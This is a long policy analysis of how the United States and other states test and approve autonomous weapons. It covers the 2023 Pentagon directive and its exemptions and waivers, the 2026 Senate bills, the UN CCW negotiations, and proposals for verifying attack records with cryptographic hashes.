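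The Department of Defense directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. It lists this task among priorities for research and development, and gives no figures for the thresholds. It also does not require a weapon to perform as well as soldiers, or better than a supervised alternative, as the Coons-Reed bill would for weapons without continuous monitoring.

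Before development, officials have to check that the planned tests meet "a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". The standard therefore gets stricter as the possible harm grows. This makes sense, because a single error limit for every weapon would be too strict for a gun on the open sea or too lax for a drone over a town. But nobody has to write down the limit for a particular weapon before its trials begin. If the weapon wrongly attacks four ambulances in 1,000, officials can then decide that rate is acceptable. They could prevent this by recording a limit for each protected class, such as ambulances, when they approve the test plan.

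### What the tests must cover

The directive's testing rules apply regardless of how the department buys a weapon or whether DOT&E, its operational test office, oversees the programme. Even a weapon that skips senior review must therefore be tested. Testers must use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts. They must also look for unexpected behaviour and repeat cyber tests as the weapon develops.

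Before a weapon that uses AI is fielded, testers must show that engineers can reprogram its software with new data quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. That would help if an enemy started painting decoys in a new way. But until the correction has gone through full trials, the army must withdraw the weapon, restrict it, or trust the correction without them.

The 2012 version of the directive required tests after any change that followed the initial operational trials, and tests of every new or revised operating state. The 2023 version makes much of this testing depend on directions from DOT&E. The office can therefore avoid needless trials after minor changes, but only if it has enough staff to tell which changes are minor.

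Responsibility for writing testable requirements is also divided. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. For AI, the under secretary works with the department's chief digital and AI officer on testable requirements for the department's five ethical principles, under which AI has to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The software that chooses the target is often the part that uses AI. Testers cannot run a trial on a principle such as "equitable" until someone turns it into a measurable requirement, which could be a limit on how much more often a weapon wrongly selects people who walk with a stick than other people.

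### Senior review and who signs

Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, sign both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The table compares what they have to verify.

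| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, training and procedures allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits | No separate check |
| People and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use account for the risks to them | No separate check |
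| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon's performance and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Monitoring | No separate check | A system is in place to notice changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The directive lists the risk to people who are not targets as a separate item only in the review before development, when no one has yet tested the finished weapon. The later review covers this risk indirectly. The officials must verify that safeguards minimise failures, which the directive defines as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels, and the lawyers must find the weapon consistent with the law of war. But the three officials are not required to look at how many civilian vehicles the weapon wrongly selected in its trials.

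The later review also requires tests to "assess" performance, but it sets no minimum level that the weapon must reach. A test report concluding that a weapon performs badly would still meet this requirement. The officials can refuse to sign, so what happens to a weapon with mediocre results depends on their judgment.

Companies and laboratories can do a good deal of work before the first approval, because formal development begins only after engineers have reviewed the preliminary design in most programmes, and at a formal decision called Milestone B in the largest ones. The second approval is harder to avoid, because the department counts any operational use as fielding, including the use of prototypes, such as sending twenty experimental drones to a war.

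A working group advises the three officials. Its members represent the department's lawyers, its digital and AI office, its operational test office (DOT&E), and others. None of them signs the approval, so DOT&E can warn that a weapon had too few trials but cannot block it for that reason.

An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures are substantial enough to take it outside the earlier approval. The directive does not define "substantial". Moving a drone from the desert to a city would presumably qualify. Retraining is less clear, but officials could require a new approval whenever a retrained version exceeds one of its error limits, the same trigger as for a new legal review.

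### Which weapons skip the senior review

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon, and the exemptions depend mainly on whether someone supervises the weapon and what it attacks.

| Weapon and use | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | No |
| Supervised weapon that defends a base, ship or vehicle with people in it against a sudden or massed attack, and fires only at objects | No |
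| Supervised weapon that defends a deployed drone or unmanned vessel, and fires only at objects | No |
| Any autonomous weapon that uses only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some jammers | No |
| Supervised weapon that hunts for parked enemy vehicles | Yes |
| Supervised weapon that selects people as targets | Yes |
| Unsupervised weapon that fires at objects, even to defend a base | Yes |

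The launcher that protects a supply depot from attack drones would not need the review while a person supervises it. If the depot's commander wanted to leave it unsupervised at night, the three officials in Washington would have to approve. The directive requires senior commanders to make sure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that would end its exemption.

"Objects" here includes objects with people inside. A helicopter is military equipment, which the directive calls materiel, and so is an aircraft misidentified as a drone. The Patriot batteries that shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 were defending people against missiles while supervised by their crews, and a similar weapon would probably qualify for the exemption today.

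The exemption for weapons that protect drones, added in 2023, does not require the attack to be sudden or massed, or the defence to be local. A lawyer could argue that it covers a supervised aircraft that escorts drones over enemy territory and picks out air-defence vehicles that threaten them. Such an aircraft would be much closer to an offensive weapon than a gun that fires at incoming missiles. The department also accepts some risk to civilians under this exemption to protect machines, rather than crews as in the older exemptions.

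Whether a weapon counts as supervised depends on its design, and testers do not have to show how often real operators stop an attack in time. In the invented saturation attack, the supervisor stopped four of 200 wrong attacks. Such a weapon might still count as supervised because it has a working stop button and an operator trained to press it. The department could fix this by granting the exemption only to weapons whose operators have stopped a set share of wrong attacks in trials.

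The Department of Defense wants programmes to document any decision that a weapon is exempt from review, both before development and again before fielding. But the working group advises on whether a weapon needs review only when a service or agency asks. If a programme manager wrongly concludes that a weapon is exempt, the mistake may therefore go unchecked.

For weapons that need the review, the directive applies the same list of checks to supervised and unsupervised use. When nobody can intervene, it does not require more trials, lower error limits or evidence about the worst run of errors. The officials can demand these under the sliding scale, because mistakes by an unsupervised weapon may have worse consequences, but less cautious officials could approve an unsupervised weapon on the same evidence they would accept for a supervised one.

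The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, cyber weapons, or software that recommends targets without being part of a weapon. In a June 2026 letter about the coming revision, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned the department about the risks of autonomous weapons. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the senator also asked about targeting advice from AI. A program that gives an operator 100 targets an hour to approve may cause as many wrongful attacks as an autonomous weapon, but the directive would not require anyone to test that program.

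### What officials may waive in an emergency

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review. Any of the officials who sign approvals can request the waiver. Suppose an enemy starts jamming the links to US drones in the first week of a war, and a company has software that would let the drones find targets on their own. The deputy secretary could send the drones into combat with that software without waiting for three signatures.

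The 2012 version expressly excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 version drops that exclusion, but the review is probably still required. The waiver covers the senior officials' approval and the checks that go with it, while a separate paragraph of the directive requires the services to review every such weapon for consistency with the law of war. Another section requires testing. A waiver should therefore remove the senior officials' confirmation that the legal review and the tests are complete, but both would still have to be done.

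In an emergency, that distinction could easily disappear. A service that has only nine days before the drones leave may complete a thin legal review and a few dozen trials, and nobody outside the service has to judge whether these were enough. The directive puts no time limit on a waiver. Officials could reduce the danger by limiting each waiver to the targets and area that made the need urgent, and having it expire after, say, 90 days. That would often be long enough to run some of the missing trials.

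### Human Rights Watch's criticisms and the replies

Human Rights Watch argued in its 2013 review that the directive was a useful but weak first restraint. Officials could approve the weapons the group wanted banned, waive the review in an emergency, or change the policy when it no longer suited them. The policy also did not bind the CIA. The group regards "appropriate levels of human judgment" as a poor substitute for requiring meaningful human control.

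Michael Horowitz, who directed the office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and "lays out requirements" for such weapons (Breaking Defense, 2023). He called the update "not a major policy change" and presented it mainly as a clarification. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls the senior review "incredibly rigorous".

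Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, responded to the demand for meaningful human control in a 2015 paper for CNAS. In their account, people control a weapon if they make informed decisions about using it and have enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control its use effectively. Much of this control, including testing, comes before launch.

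Their reply is reasonable for a weapon that has a narrow task and is supported by good evidence. But it makes control depend on the quality of the tests, and the directive sets no minimum for them. Human Rights Watch has good reason to object to the waiver and to how easily the department can change its own rules. Its objection that the standard is vague is also fair, although a more precise standard need not be a ban. The department could keep the word "appropriate" and still publish the levels of judgment it considers appropriate for, say, an anti-missile gun and a drone that hunts vehicles in towns.

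### The record of reviews

According to a statement from 2019, seven years after the first directive, no weapon had yet needed senior review. There are at least two possible explanations. The best-known autonomous weapons in US service, such as the Phalanx gun, were exempt, and drones whose operators chose each target were classed as semi-autonomous. The armed services may also have avoided proposing weapons that would need the review, since programme managers with deadlines have good reason to prefer designs that avoid it. If so, the requirement restrained the services even though no weapon was reviewed.

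Little has become public since. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that Pentagon officials "repeatedly declined" to discuss specific weapons in the context of the review. Bajak's *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (2023) reports that such decisions might come sooner because of Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap unmanned systems within two years.

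Some secrecy is justified. If the department announced that it had reviewed a certain drone, an enemy would learn that the drone could probably attack without a radio link and that jamming might not stop it. A yearly count of reviews, refusals and waivers would reveal much less. If the count showed that officials had refused five of the twelve weapons they reviewed, the public would have some reason to believe that the process was strict. Congress can judge this better than the public can, because the defence act for 2025 requires the department to send it annual reports through 2029 on approving and deploying lethal autonomous weapons.

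### The test office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 so that someone other than the people buying a weapon would judge its operational tests. Under the Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, the office oversees standards for realistic trials of these weapons and approves the operational test plans of the largest programmes. It also evaluates whether the weapons it oversees have met the standards and decides which later changes to them require new tests.

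In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46. He expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year and argued that it would remove duplicated work. The savings claim has some basis, because the services run most trials themselves and can run the same trials with a smaller office in Washington.

The cut puts the independent review of test results at risk. Finding a wrong assumption in an assurance case takes an experienced analyst with time and no stake in the weapon. The directive also gives DOT&E more discretion over retesting than it had in 2012. An overworked office could use that discretion to let changes through with little scrutiny, or it could order full trials for everything because it has no time to look closely. Ordering full trials for everything would frustrate the leaders who made the cut to speed up fielding.

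### The 2026 drive for speed

The department reorganised its work on unmanned weapons several times in 2026. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that around the start of July Hegseth ordered the department to create a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, with direct access to its leadership. In the autumn he issued guidance to shorten the department's approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

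Soldiers at a base without defences may die in a drone attack while a launcher awaits approval. But a supervised launcher that fires at drones is already exempt from senior review, so the department can only approve it faster by shortening the ordinary steps, such as contracts, legal review and trials. Cutting six months of contract negotiations would not affect civilians, but if the department cut the test flights past a disarmed launcher, it might not discover that the launcher would fire at gliders.

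The largest change is a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. It is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters and begin work by 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The officials planning it want "service-like authorities", including powers to buy equipment, and intend to discuss these with Congress by the end of 2026. They write that the Secretary can delegate the available authorities if Congress does not legislate.

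A new command that both buys and uses weapons would complicate the directive's division of labour. The Department of Defense makes the armed services, Special Operations Command and the department's agencies responsible for testing autonomous weapons and arranging legal reviews. Other combatant commands, which run military operations, must use the weapons as tested and approved. The new command would need both sets of duties, but the 2023 list of bodies responsible for testing and reviews does not include it. Special Operations Command already buys and uses weapons, which shows that the directive can assign both sets of duties to one command. The new directive would only need to add the new command to the list, but until then the command could receive a weapon without anyone being clearly responsible for testing it.

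Having buyers and users in the same organisation can help testing, since operators can tell engineers within days that a display confuses them. It can also remove a useful check, because a commander who needs a weapon next month would oversee the people who decide whether it is ready. Senator Gallego raised a related concern about the existing Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, asking whether it had dedicated staff to analyse civilian harm while weapons are being developed, tested and fielded.

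The White House also called for better testing in a June memorandum. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security, and requested plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Standard methods could let officials compare results between weapons. They may do little for public scrutiny, since the memorandum allows some of them to remain classified. Methods for AI in general also will not establish how many ambulances a weapon can wrongly select in testing and still be approved.

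### The dispute with AI companies

The same drive for speed led to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. On 9 January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the association calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

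Anthropic's objection to the weapons was largely about reliability. In a February statement, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence but argued that the AI models of the time were not reliable enough to power them. He said the company had offered to work with the department on research to improve reliability, but that the department had not accepted. Tests could in principle confirm or refute the claim about reliability for a particular weapon and use, but neither side pointed to published trials that had done so.

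OpenAI reached an agreement with the department soon afterwards. The published terms bar the department from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or policy requires human control. The directive requires human judgment but lets the department decide how much, so this term restricts the department less than it might appear to. The terms also repeat the 2023 directive's requirement for rigorous verification, validation and testing before deployment. The department already had that duty, and the published clause adds no error limit. But the clause cites the 2023 version by date, so the contract may preserve the duty even if the department weakens the directive.

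The White House memorandum later ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system that troops depend on. This makes military sense, because a supplier that could switch off a missile defence during an attack would be dangerous. But the order also means that a company that discovers a flaw in a weapon's software cannot withdraw the software on its own authority. The department would need a fast way for suppliers to report such flaws and for commanders to suspend the weapon.

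### The Senate bills of June 2026

Four proposals by Democratic senators would have written some of these safeguards into law, where the department could not remove them by itself.

| Sponsors | Main safeguard | Position under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Coons and Jack Reed | Verification of a weapon lapses after three years, and the department has a list of testing duties | Approval has no expiry date |
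| Mark Kelly | DOT&E must certify weapons that can act unsupervised, after tests against an adversary | DOT&E advises and evaluates but cannot block a weapon |
| Adam Schiff | A weapon may not select new targets when communications fail | The weapon may do so if officials have approved that use |
| Kirsten Gillibrand | Senior officials must approve in writing | Senior officials must approve, with exemptions and a waiver |

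Because verification under the Coons-Reed bill would expire after three years, weapons that nobody had thought to re-examine would come up for review. In that time an enemy may replace most of its vehicles and decoys while the weapon's software stays the same. For software that changes often, the main safeguard would have to be testing after each significant change, because an army that retrains a weapon every two weeks would go through 78 versions before the verification lapsed.

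Kelly's proposal would do most to strengthen the evidence. It would turn DOT&E's advice into a condition of approval, and it would apply based on what a weapon can do, whereas the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons based on how the department intends to use them. A drone that can complete a mission alone, but whose operators currently choose every target, could count as semi-autonomous under the directive and still need certification under Kelly's rule. It would then already be certified if a commander later wanted to stop choosing the targets. But DOT&E has lost half its staff and might take so long to certify weapons that the department would press for exemptions, so the rule would need to come with money for testers.

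Schiff's rule has a precedent in a 2012 Department of Defense directive, which required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be unable to select new targets by themselves after losing communications. The 2023 version dropped that requirement. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets after losing communications would now have an autonomous mode. It would normally need senior review, but officials could approve it, which Schiff's rule would prevent.

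The rule would be easy to test, since testers can jam the link and watch what the drone does. But it would let an enemy protect targets by jamming. A compromise might let the drone select new targets only if they are military by nature and inside an area the commander has approved for unsupervised use. Any such rule also has to cover weapons like the Harpy, which are meant to work without a link.

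Gillibrand's requirement of written approval would take almost no effort to meet, and it would let investigators establish, after a wrongful attack, who accepted which test results. A signature alone would show only that someone had agreed, so the requirement would be more useful if officials also had to record the error limit they applied and any tests they went without.

A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, the Arms Control Association reported, and the Senate's version of the annual defence bill was their most likely route into law. That bill has to pass in some form nearly every year, but negotiators from both houses of Congress first agree on a common text and drop many provisions. In the text they produced in December 2026, the table of contents lists no section on autonomous weapons under Title I, on procurement, or Title II, on research and testing, where a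 duty to test such weapons would most naturally appear. The act could still contain a rule elsewhere, for instance among its general provisions, but without one the department remains free to decide how much proof an unsupervised weapon needs.

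## What other states and the international talks require

Few governments publish as much as the United States about how they approve autonomous weapons. The British, Australian and Dutch governments have described their methods in general terms, but none appears to have published a limit on how often a weapon may attack the wrong target. Diplomats at the United Nations have agreed on a description of these weapons and a list of measures for controlling them, but have not agreed to negotiate a treaty.

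### British, Australian and Dutch rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers all military AI, from office software to weapons. Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for its AI. Project teams assess the ethical risks of each system, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. The evidence must address the ministry's five principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. For a drone that hunts vehicles, the evidence might include trials of how often the drone fails and checks that its operators know when to expect failures. Military lawyers separately conduct the legal review that Article 36 requires.

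Since 2022 British policy has also required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its limits beforehand, so the policy does not rule out unsupervised use. The government says it has no intention of developing "fully autonomous" weapons, but it declined to adopt the working definition that a House of Lords committee asked for in 2023. Without a definition, outsiders cannot tell whether a drone sent unsupervised into an empty valley for an hour would count as fully autonomous.

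Australia's 2019 paper for the UN talks describes its "system of control", with checks at every stage from design to the review of completed attacks. Defence lawyers conduct the legal review. Australia has also added a functional review to its guide, in which reviewers ask for performance data on each targeting task. This makes its published method more specific about evidence than those of the other two countries. Reviewers decide how much human control each weapon needs, so there is no general rule for unsupervised use. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), a technical report by Australian defence scientists, includes a checklist and a risk matrix but does not bind the armed forces.

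In the Netherlands, a committee of lawyers and other defence officials reviews new weapons and advises the defence minister. Dutch policy requires "meaningful human control". In 2015, two government advisory bodies argued that people can exercise this control in a "wider loop" by deciding to use a weapon when they know the target and its surroundings, even if nobody can stop the weapon afterwards. On that view, a careful commander could lawfully launch an unsupervised weapon.

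Britain, Australia and the Netherlands do not appear to require a weapon to match or outperform soldiers. The depot launcher would wrongly attack 15 of every 1,000 crewed aircraft if nobody supervised it. An official in any of the three governments who received that result would have no published figure to compare it with, and would have to decide what error rate was acceptable for that weapon in that place.

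### China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine

Much less is known about how China, Russia, Ukraine and Israel test and approve autonomous weapons. All but Israel have joined Additional Protocol I, which requires them to review new weapons. Israel does so voluntarily. None of the four is known to have published error limits or the results of a review.

In a 2018 paper for the UN talks, China proposed a narrow definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, with five characteristics: it is lethal, it works without human control throughout the attack, nobody can stop it once it has started, its effects are indiscriminate, and it can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A rule limited to such weapons would not apply to a drone that an operator could stop, even if it repeatedly hit ambulances in trials.

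Russia's delegate said at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control matters but that each state should choose its form, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The delegate added that autonomous weapons could greatly reduce the harm the law of war seeks to prevent. Trials could support that claim for a particular weapon, but Russia has not published any.

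Israeli manufacturers advertise some of their weapons openly. The Harpy has a brochure, for example, but it does not include how often the seeker mistakes a civilian transmitter for an enemy radar.

Ukraine has cut the time new drones take to enter service during the war. Many of its drones are semi-autonomous, meaning they can steer themselves through the last part of the flight after a person has picked the target. Engineers learn from combat within days how jamming affects a drone, which they could hardly learn as fast on a test range. But combat reports mostly record hits and misses on enemy targets, so they provide little evidence of how a drone would respond to a civilian van if nobody had chosen its target.

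### What the UN talks have drafted

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the parties told a group of government experts in 2023 to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" but did not settle whether the instrument would be binding.

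The group had already agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Such limits also reduce the number of trials a weapon needs.

By July 2026 the draft went further. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes its main provisions. The draft prohibited using a weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. It called for human judgement and control, with four measures to put this into practice. It also called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and for the functions that select and attack targets to be adequately predictable and reliable.

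The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, made more changes during the last week of talks. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, records why he removed one disputed paragraph. Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already had.

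The largest cuts came in the final 15 hours, when diplomats from the United States and Russia rewrote the text and deleted the requirement that weapons work in a "predictable and reliable" way, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua's account of the same investigation, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), says they also removed a duty to consider ethics and a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before a strike. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

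| Subject | Earlier drafts | Report adopted on 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Only objects that are military by nature (December 2025) | Limit removed before July 2026 |
| Performance | Predictable and reliable | Deleted on the last day |
| Targets found by AI | People review them before a strike | Deleted on the last day |
| Understanding | Traceable and explainable (July 2026) | People can understand the weapon's use and expected effects |

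The last entry follows den Bosch's summary of the adopted report. He said the report also covers legal prohibitions, human judgement and control, accountability, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life.

The wording "predictable and reliable" would have given reviewers a reason to ask for a weapon's error rate, though it would not have set how many errors to allow. A duty to understand a weapon's effects is easier to meet. An army could meet it with a launcher that it knows will shoot down gliders, even though that launcher would be too dangerous to leave unsupervised near an airfield.

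The experts also agreed on a description of what the elements apply to, which is quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Because the description depends on what a weapon can do, it applies whether or not a supervisor is watching. It therefore doesn't help officials decide how much more evidence they need to approve a weapon for use without a supervisor. It is also unclear whether the description covers the depot launcher, which is meant to destroy drones with nobody aboard but could kill the crew of an air ambulance.

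The December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. In den Bosch said the new wording meant the same, but a post on EJIL: Talk! questions whether it does. In a modern network, one camera may find a target, another may confirm it, and whichever weapon is closest may attack. If every part that could contribute to an attack counts as part of the weapon, Article 36 might require a state to review equipment that nobody would call a weapon. This could be sensible for testers, because a camera that works well with one recognition program may work badly with another. It could also be expensive, because ten cameras, four recognition programs and five kinds of missile can form 200 combinations.

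### The November 2026 review conference

In November the treaty's parties met in Geneva to decide what to do with the experts' work. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account that favours a treaty, Løvold (2026) reports that a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The supporters gave way in stages on the last night. At about two in the morning the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the diplomats had changed the first to "elaborate" and dropped the second.

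JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts have two years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The plan at least keeps the United States and Russia in talks that will produce a text. But either country can block any requirement for testing, and neither has to accept one in the meantime. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference did not agree to a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations.

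### What states, the Red Cross and campaigners want

Some states are content with national reviews under existing law. Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. The Lieber Institute's *The Law and LAWS* also argues that the law of war is enough. It notes that states wrote detailed rules for landmines and many tried to ban them, yet several eastern European countries have since left the ban or considered leaving because they want the weapons. This is a fair warning that countries may abandon a treaty when they feel threatened. A state that already tests its weapons strictly might also gain little from a new agreement that repeats its duties.

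Existing law does not specify how many trials a weapons review needs or how many errors are too many, and few countries are known to carry out reviews at all. A treaty could set a minimum standard for the rest. For example, it could require states to test whether each autonomous weapon avoids attacking ambulances, and to record the result, before fielding the weapon.

Many other states want a two-tier treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Switzerland made this structure one of its conditions for supporting the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol in November. France and Germany had been among 42 states that declared an earlier draft ready for negotiation in 2025. The United Kingdom did not join them (Article 36, *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*), although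 it welcomed the experts' final report a year later.

Deciding whether a weapon belongs in the first tier, which is banned, or the second, which is regulated, would depend heavily on testing. If the first tier covers weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, the same drone could be banned over a town but regulated over the open sea. Officials would need trial results from each setting to know which tier applied. A government that ran few trials might not discover that its weapon belonged in the first tier, so the treaty would also need to require the state that wants to use a weapon to prove that it does not belong there.

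The ICRC wants states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons and those aimed at people. The first rule needs a careful definition of "unpredictable". A seeker that wrongly selects one ambulance in 1,000 has a predictable error rate, though it may be impossible to predict which ambulance it will select. That could be acceptable where ambulances are rare. A seeker whose error rate jumps from one in 1,000 to one in ten for reasons its engineers cannot find is unpredictable in a much more dangerous way, and no limit on its use would make it safe.

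The second rule the ICRC proposed would ban weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, armed groups or criminals would get hold of them. Reviewers could check compliance with this rule more easily than with most, because it depends on what the weapon is designed to attack rather than how often it makes mistakes. They would still need trials to make sure that a weapon designed to attack vehicles does not also attack people on foot.

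The ICRC would limit the remaining weapons to striking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Its example of the risk with other objects is a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service before the weapon strikes. A tank's status changes far less often than a bus's, so test results for tanks are less likely to mislead the commander.

Campaigners mostly want both a ban on weapons that target people and a treaty that guarantees human control over the rest. Better test results would not persuade those who think that a machine should never decide to kill. JURIST reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch considered even the weakened September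 text a sufficient basis for starting negotiations.

Løvold concludes that states will have to pursue a treaty outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could contain strict testing rules because no opponent could veto them, but it would not bind the states that stayed out, probably including the United States and Russia. Its parties might still influence those states a little, for instance by refusing to buy weapons that had not passed the tests.

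### Checking weapons that states test in secret

In all these national systems, the government that wants a weapon also judges whether it is good enough, usually in secret. Even honest officials may be too lenient after spending years and a great deal of money on a weapon, and nobody outside will see the trials they decide to leave out. Enemies and the civilians who live where the weapon will be used have no reason to trust the officials' verdict.

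Governments also have military and commercial reasons for secrecy. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record at the talks that the final report should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. Any outside check therefore has to work without exposing most of the evidence.

One proposal is for states to agree on shared testing standards. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a Brazilian paper that proposes a standard from the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, as a way to build confidence between states. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research's *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (2026) contains common scenarios for this kind of analysis.

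Shared test methods would make results comparable. Suppose two armies each report that their drones wrongly select one civilian vehicle in 1,000. The first army tested in empty desert at noon and the second in a town at dusk, so the second drone is probably much better. If both armies had to use the same mix of scenes, their results would show this before either approved its drone. But a shared method does not set an error limit unless it includes one, and it cannot show that an army ran the tests honestly. A trusted laboratory would also have to keep some of the scenes hidden from developers.

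States could also exchange information on how they conduct reviews, as the Netherlands and Switzerland encouraged in a joint 2017 paper on weapons reviews. A small country with three military lawyers could learn from Australia which data to request and which mistakes to avoid, and might then reject a weapon it would otherwise have wrongly approved. The exchange would show other governments that a state has a sound procedure, but not whether the state followed it for a particular drone or what the drone did in its trials.

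A state that buys weapons abroad can refuse to pay until it has seen the test results or run its own trials, so it can learn a good deal about a weapon before approving it. Buyers have no such leverage over weapons that a country builds only for itself.

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, suggests a way to check attacks after they happen. Their treaty would require a person to decide on each attack, and armies would keep records to prove it. Each record would include what the sensors detected, what the operator saw and what the operator ordered. A computer would calculate a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from the record, and the army would send only this code to an international organisation. Nobody could reconstruct the record from the code, so the army would give away no secrets. If someone later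 accused the army of an unlawful attack, it could hand the record to inspectors, who would calculate the code again and see whether it matched the original, which it would not if even one pixel had been altered.

Inspectors would not need to open every record. Suppose an army has sealed 500 records, and in 25 of those cases no person made the decision. If the inspectors open 60 at random, they have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 25. But the code proves only that nobody changed a record after sealing it. The army could seal a false record or leave out an attack, so inspectors would also need satellite pictures, wreckage or witnesses to learn which attacks took place.

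Reviewers of a new version of a weapon already in supervised use could use these records to see which targets the old version selected and how often operators stopped it. The records would be less useful for approving unsupervised use, because they come from attacks that a person controlled. A weapon that has never been used in an attack has no such records.

But an army could use the same kind of code before approval. It could seal its test plan and error limits before the first trial, then seal the results of every trial as they came in. If the weapon later destroyed a school bus, investigators could open the files and see whether officials had raised the error limits after learning how the weapon performed.
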